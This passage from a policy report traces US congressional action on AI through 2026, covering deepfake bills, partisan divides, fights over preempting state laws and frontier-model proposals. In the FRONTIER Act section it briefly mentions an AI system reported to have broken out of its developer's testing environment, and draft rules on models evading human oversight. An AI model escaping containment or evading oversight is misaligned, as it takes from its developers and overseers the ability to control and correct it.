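The only two House members who voted against the bill were Republicans, Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Eric Burlison of Missouri. Massie called the bill a slippery slope and ripe for abuse, an objection close to the one digital rights groups made. Nearly every Democrat who distrusted Trump's FTC still voted yes.

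Platforms had a year to prepare, so the removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites about then, according to a notice carried by Newsroom America the next day. It has since opened a page where people can report a platform that misses the deadline (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). These complaints will show where platforms do too little. They will reveal little about the critics' main fear, that platforms will remove lawful posts, because people whose lawful posts have disappeared have no reason to use the form.

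### The right to sue

Two other bills would let individuals sue. The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over AI-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness, a right that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had sought at the Senate forums in 2023. According to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for such copies as well as remove them on request. The Senate Judiciary Committee scheduled its vote on the bill for 18 June 2026.

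The DEFIANCE Act is narrower and has advanced further. It would let a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake sue anyone who knowingly made or shared it, or who asked for and received it, without consent. The defendant must have known of, or recklessly ignored, the lack of consent, and labelling the image as fake would be no defence. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page on a site that tracks members' stated positions, gives the damages as $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym.

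The bill failed to pass the Senate in June 2024 because one senator, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, objected to unanimous consent. She thought the text was too broad and that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. Axios' *Catch me up* (2024) reports that Schumer complained that "only one member" had blocked the bill. Six weeks later the Senate passed the bill with no objection, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended.

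Several groups that had opposed the Take It Down Act's removal duty preferred letting victims sue. The Center for Democracy and Technology endorsed the 2024 version of the DEFIANCE Act, and Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* promotes the current version as protecting victims without censoring online speech. To sue, a victim has to identify the culprit and pay a lawyer, but a court hears both sides before it orders anything, which a platform working to a 48-hour deadline cannot do.

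The sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, amid an outcry over AI-generated sexual images of women. The next week its House sponsors, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Democrat of New York, and Laurel Lee, Republican of Florida, held a news conference with Paris Hilton, who has campaigned for the bill. They said talks with House leaders were making progress, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. According to The African Mirror's *They sold my pain for clicks*, Nancy Mace, three other Republican women and progressive Democrats also attended, and the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, had spoken favourably of the bill a few days earlier.

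By July there had still been no vote. Four people working closely on the bill told Politico's Playbook newsletter that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a legislative victory before a possible 2028 presidential run. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) quotes one of them saying that nothing stood in the bill's way "except that they don't want her to have this."

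Jim Jordan of Ohio, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill a "very important piece of legislation" and said he was talking to Lee about it, but had no committee action planned. Johnson said he supported it but was unsure where it stood in committee, according to Wheeler, in *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It*. Lee said she had "growing concern" about the delay and that the reported motive should not prevent a vote. Ocasio-Cortez made the accusation herself a week later, according to DeFrank (2026), in *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*.

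The claim is plausible but unproven. Politico's sources were unnamed and wanted the bill to pass, so they had a reason to embarrass the leadership. No Republican leader has confirmed the motive. The House had also failed to vote on the bill in late 2024, when a 2028 presidential run was further off. On the other hand, the leaders have offered no other explanation. Semblen, which counts only members' own words, lists eight members in favour, five of them Republicans, and none against.

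Johnson's uncertainty about the committee also only partly explains why the House has not voted on the bill. The Senate's version is being held at the House desk and has not gone to Jordan's committee, so House leaders could bring it directly to the floor. They could use the same fast procedure as for the Take It Down Act, though passage would then require a two-thirds majority.

By the end of 2024, both deepfake bills had passed the Senate without a dissenting vote but had failed to get through the House. The Senate then passed both again, so Cruz's chairmanship of a Senate committee cannot by itself explain the different results. The House voted on his bill ten and a half weeks after the Senate did, while the DEFIANCE Act has waited more than ten months for a House vote. Cruz's bill had the first lady's public support and a pledge from House leaders, whereas the DEFIANCE Act's best-known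 sponsor was a Democrat whom Republicans expected to campaign against.

The bills also differ in content, and some Republicans may prefer criminal penalties to lawsuits, so the comparison does not prove that sponsorship determined the outcome. It does show that the House need not act on a bill the Senate passed unanimously. Members who support a bill can't easily force the leadership to schedule it, and leaders can avoid a vote without saying they oppose the bill.

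Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November 2026 to press for a vote, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported. She appeared with Ocasio-Cortez and Lee and cited research finding that 83 of the 156 women in the 119th Congress had been depicted in explicit deepfakes, according to Open Magazine's *‘Over 50 Million Impacted’* (2026). On 2 December the bill was still at the House desk. If the House does not pass it before the Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

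## Has Congress become more partisan on AI since 2024?

The parties in Congress disagree more openly about AI than they did in 2024, mostly over how strictly to regulate AI companies and whether to override state laws. It is hard to say how much of that disagreement is new, because the main studies of members' positions cover different years and measure different things, and members disagree more than the lopsided recorded votes on AI suggest.

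### Measuring members' positions

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news outlet NOTUS, published a survey of Congress. She collected public statements and bills from as many members as she could, then classified each member as generally positive toward AI, generally critical, or mixed. She reports classifying 256 members, but her party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Less than 15 percent of the Republicans were critical, and less than 15 percent of the Democrats were positive.

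Mathur acknowledged that her method was subjective. She usually counted members who had sponsored AI safeguards as critical and members who wanted deregulation as positive. A Democrat who is excited about AI in medicine but wants to keep state safety laws could therefore count as a critic, which makes the percentages a better guide to members' views on regulation than on the technology. The survey also leaves out about half of Congress because those members had said too little to classify. They may have weaker opinions, in which case the parties as a whole are less divided than the sample.

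Mathur emailed every member to check her classifications. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 more sent statements. Her first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, and their press staff quickly objected that the label was too simple. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned at a roundtable that the country might face "a revolution" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects. He then sent Mathur a statement that also praised the innovation AI was making possible, and she moved him to the mixed group.

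A dozen members is about nine percent of the Democrats in the survey, so these changes noticeably narrowed the party gap. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to positive. The final figures partly reflect how offices wanted to be seen, and many Democratic offices evidently did not want their members to look hostile to AI.

Mathur's survey covers a single moment and cannot show a trend, so she relied on members' recollections for that. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat who entered the House in 2023, told her that much of the earlier bipartisanship "ground to a halt", and he partly blamed Trump's hands-off approach. Two Republicans, Troy Downing of Montana and Vince Fong of California, said Democrats wanted heavier regulation but didn't say when the difference emerged.

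Heonuk Ha, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found nearly the opposite pattern in 204 earlier AI bills, introduced between 2021 and 2024, as he explained in the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025). Democrats sponsored about 70 percent of them, and their bills described AI more positively than Republicans' did. Democrats more often wrote about education and public welfare, and Republicans about defense and security risks.

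Ha used software to sort summaries of 50 to 100 words into five themes by their wording, and named the themes himself. He then scored each summary's tone using a list of words labelled positive or negative. He noted that short summaries can omit important details and that counting words can miss context. A summary that mentioned protecting patients and improving their care could score as positive even if the bill imposed strict rules on the companies involved.

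The two studies can't be read as a before-and-after comparison, because a Democrat who sponsored a bill on AI education in 2023 and one on AI safeguards in 2026 might look positive in Ha's study and critical in Mathur's without having changed any opinion.

Public opinion data are one reason to think some views really did shift. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks Americans' attitudes, found that Republicans on average supported developing AI more than Democrats did from December 2024 onward, just after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It suggests that people may be more comfortable with a powerful technology when their own party is in power. This explanation is untested, and members of Congress may not behave like voters.

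### What might make AI a party issue

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) proposes four "partisan triggers". The first is how legislators define the problem. Some state lawmakers who could agree about the general risks of AI split along party lines when the argument turned to racial or social equity. The second is the policy tool, since a disclosure requirement divides the parties less than a binding restriction. The third is who participates, because both parties may trust an academic witness while one of them distrusts a civil rights group or a technology executive. The fourth is the existing policy area to which legislators attach AI. If they treat an AI bill as a criminal justice bill, for example, they bring their parties' existing positions on criminal justice to it.

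The evidence comes from state legislatures. The three researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received responses from 129 offices, about 2 percent. They also studied four laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022. Because they chose only laws that passed, they could not observe bills that failed because of partisanship. Nearly all of this predates the release of ChatGPT and the lobbying that followed it.

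Their most useful idea for understanding Congress is "pseudo-consensus". They argue that Republicans may accept a light rule because it costs companies little and implicitly approves the use of AI, while Democrats accept the same rule as a first step toward stronger ones. The agreement breaks down when someone proposes a stronger rule. The inquiries of 2023 and 2024 fit this description fairly well, since both put off decisions on mandatory testing and state laws.

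Research on state voting has had similar results. Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado told the Niskanen Center that Democratic state legislators were more interested in AI bills that protected consumers, while he and his colleagues found no clear party pattern on other AI bills, such as those meant to attract investment. His data ended in 2022.

### A 99–1 vote on state laws

In December 2024, the House task force treated preemption as a subject for study. Five months later, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill containing Trump's tax and spending plans. The House narrowly passed the bill, CFO Dive reported, but members were voting on the whole package. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it and later said she had not known about the moratorium.

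Senate rules restrict what a budget bill can contain, so Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money. States that wanted certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure would have to hold off on regulating AI. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their states had useful AI laws, and some worried about losing the broadband subsidies. Most Republican governors also signed a letter against the moratorium.

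Cruz needed the support of Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican whose state had passed a law against AI copies of musicians' voices. They agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws and for child safety. Critics noted that even an exempted law might lose its protection if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Cantwell, by then the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said the deal would give technology companies a "brand-new shield" against lawsuits and state rules, according to IAPP.

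Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against it.

Senators agreed much less than the vote suggests. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats were united against the moratorium, so four Republican defections were enough to remove it. The Markup (2025) attributed its defeat to "a handful of Republicans". After Blackburn abandoned the compromise, Cruz withdrew it, urged the Senate to drop the moratorium and voted to do so himself, though he had not changed his mind. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote him as saying that the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

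Blackburn and Cantwell opposed the moratorium but not every federal standard. They wanted a standard in place before states lost their powers, while Cruz was willing to restrain the states first. In a statement reproduced by Hendrix (2025), in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, Blackburn said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal laws on children's online safety and privacy, which she expected to preempt state laws. Cantwell said that removing the moratorium would let senators work together on a national AI framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

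The Senate never held a recorded vote on the compromise by itself, so nobody knows how many Republicans would have supported it. Cruz's confidence that it would pass suggests most would have.

### The defense bill and Trump's order

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, led the effort, backed by Republican leaders. Members of the defense committees resisted, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) describes Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors as fiercely opposed. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, announced that a supermajority of its members had voted against any preemption provision.

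In a letter opposing the idea, Rep. Matsui (2025) cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. That included 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of both Republicans and independents. The survey is good evidence that voters in both parties want some kind of rules, but supporters of a single federal rule and supporters of state rules could both have given this answer.

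On 2 December Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Republican leaders were still looking for another bill to include it in.

Nine days later Trump signed an order against state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal money. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" laws, and states that had them would lose access to some remaining broadband funds. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants, an idea from the AI Action Plan.

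Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state rules. The bill could not preempt state laws on child safety, a state's own use of AI or, for the most part, data centers. The exception for child safety addressed part of Blackburn's objection to the moratorium, but the order allowed action against state laws without requiring federal protections first.

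### Mandatory rules, with sponsors from both parties

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a compromise, a draft bill called the Great American AI Act, which had three Republican and three Democratic backers. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use the models.

In exchange, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year would have taken on federal duties, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Each would publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also cover the security of the company's models and the danger of a model evading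 human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. According to Mintz (2026), developers would also need audits from private bodies designated as independent verification organizations.

This small group had gone further than either bipartisan inquiry, but it lacked its parties' support. The day the draft came out, a commission of House Democrats said it could not support a bill that "does not meet the enormity of the moment." One of the commission's leaders was Ted Lieu, who had co-chaired the 2024 task force with Obernolte. Mollenkamp reports in *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* that Lieu shared Trahan's sense of urgency but thought she had not built enough agreement. He also said the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders.

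The AFL-CIO, the main labor federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the preemption clause. So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group whose president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, called it a "generational mistake." He objected that it would stop states from going beyond the federal rules as new harms appeared. Trahan's office replied that rules for frontier models belonged at the federal level and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. The draft would have replaced state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the value of trading them for federal rules depended on whether the federal duties were stronger than what states had already passed or might soon pass.

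Scalise did not embrace the draft either. He supported preemption but said he would look to Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, for a bill.

On 23 July the same six members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. They left out the June draft's sections on workers, cybersecurity and research but kept the rules for frontier developers. Developers' duties vary by company size and include independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The sponsors still wanted a uniform national standard on transparency, audits and catastrophic risk "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

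They stressed different things. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that the bill spared small companies from federal red tape. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents should not stay secret. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called AI risk a "four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, responded more favorably than it had in June but still wanted major revisions.

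The bill went to Guthrie's committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The Democrats who rejected the June draft will care a great deal about whether that text lets states keep stronger laws.

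Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, took a stricter approach in a September 2025 bill. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to an Energy Department testing program, and would fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without taking part. The Obernolte-Trahan approach would leave much of the checking to private auditors. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy have put forward another proposal, SAFE AI, but only as an outline. Backing an outline is a weaker cross-party commitment than sponsoring a full bill, because much of the disagreement over AI laws concerns their exact wording.

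### Divisions within the parties

Republican leaders favour preemption of state AI laws, and most organised opposition in Congress comes from Democrats. But enough Republicans have opposed it that it has failed twice, and three Democrats sponsored a version of it. On binding rules for frontier developers, Hawley, a Republican, wants more federal control than many Democrats have proposed, while Trahan, a Democrat, is prepared to limit state powers to get a federal law.

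Other proposals split members along different lines. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Democrats, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a pause on building AI data centers until Congress regulated AI. In a Gallup poll that month, 75 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans opposed having an AI data center in their area. Sanders later proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in major AI firms and share the returns with the public. Trump said he would discuss government stakes with the companies. Hawley, usually one of the industry's harshest Republican critics, disliked government ownership but was open to taxing AI companies to pay for a public fund, Mollenkamp reported.

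In September 2026, warnings from people who worked at AI companies prompted new proposals from members of both parties. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Trump continued to resist regulation. Trump had set up federal reviews of new frontier models in June, but companies were not legally required to take part.

### After the 2026 election

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will control the schedule and committees when the 120th Congress begins in January 2027. The Senate's 60-vote threshold and Trump's veto will remain, so a law that imposes new duties on AI companies will probably need Republican support or his consent.

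The change also makes the argument among Democrats more important. Lieu said in June that his commission would have a framework ready by the end of the year for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, to use if the party won. Trahan is revising her bill at the same time. A proposed select committee on AI could combine work now spread across many committees, but select committees often cannot send bills to the floor.

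The outgoing Congress still has to finish a defense bill, and the Senate's version includes export controls on advanced AI chips. In 2025 the Senate backed a similar measure from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, but negotiators left it out of the final law. The new controls will take effect only if the House accepts them and the bill becomes law.
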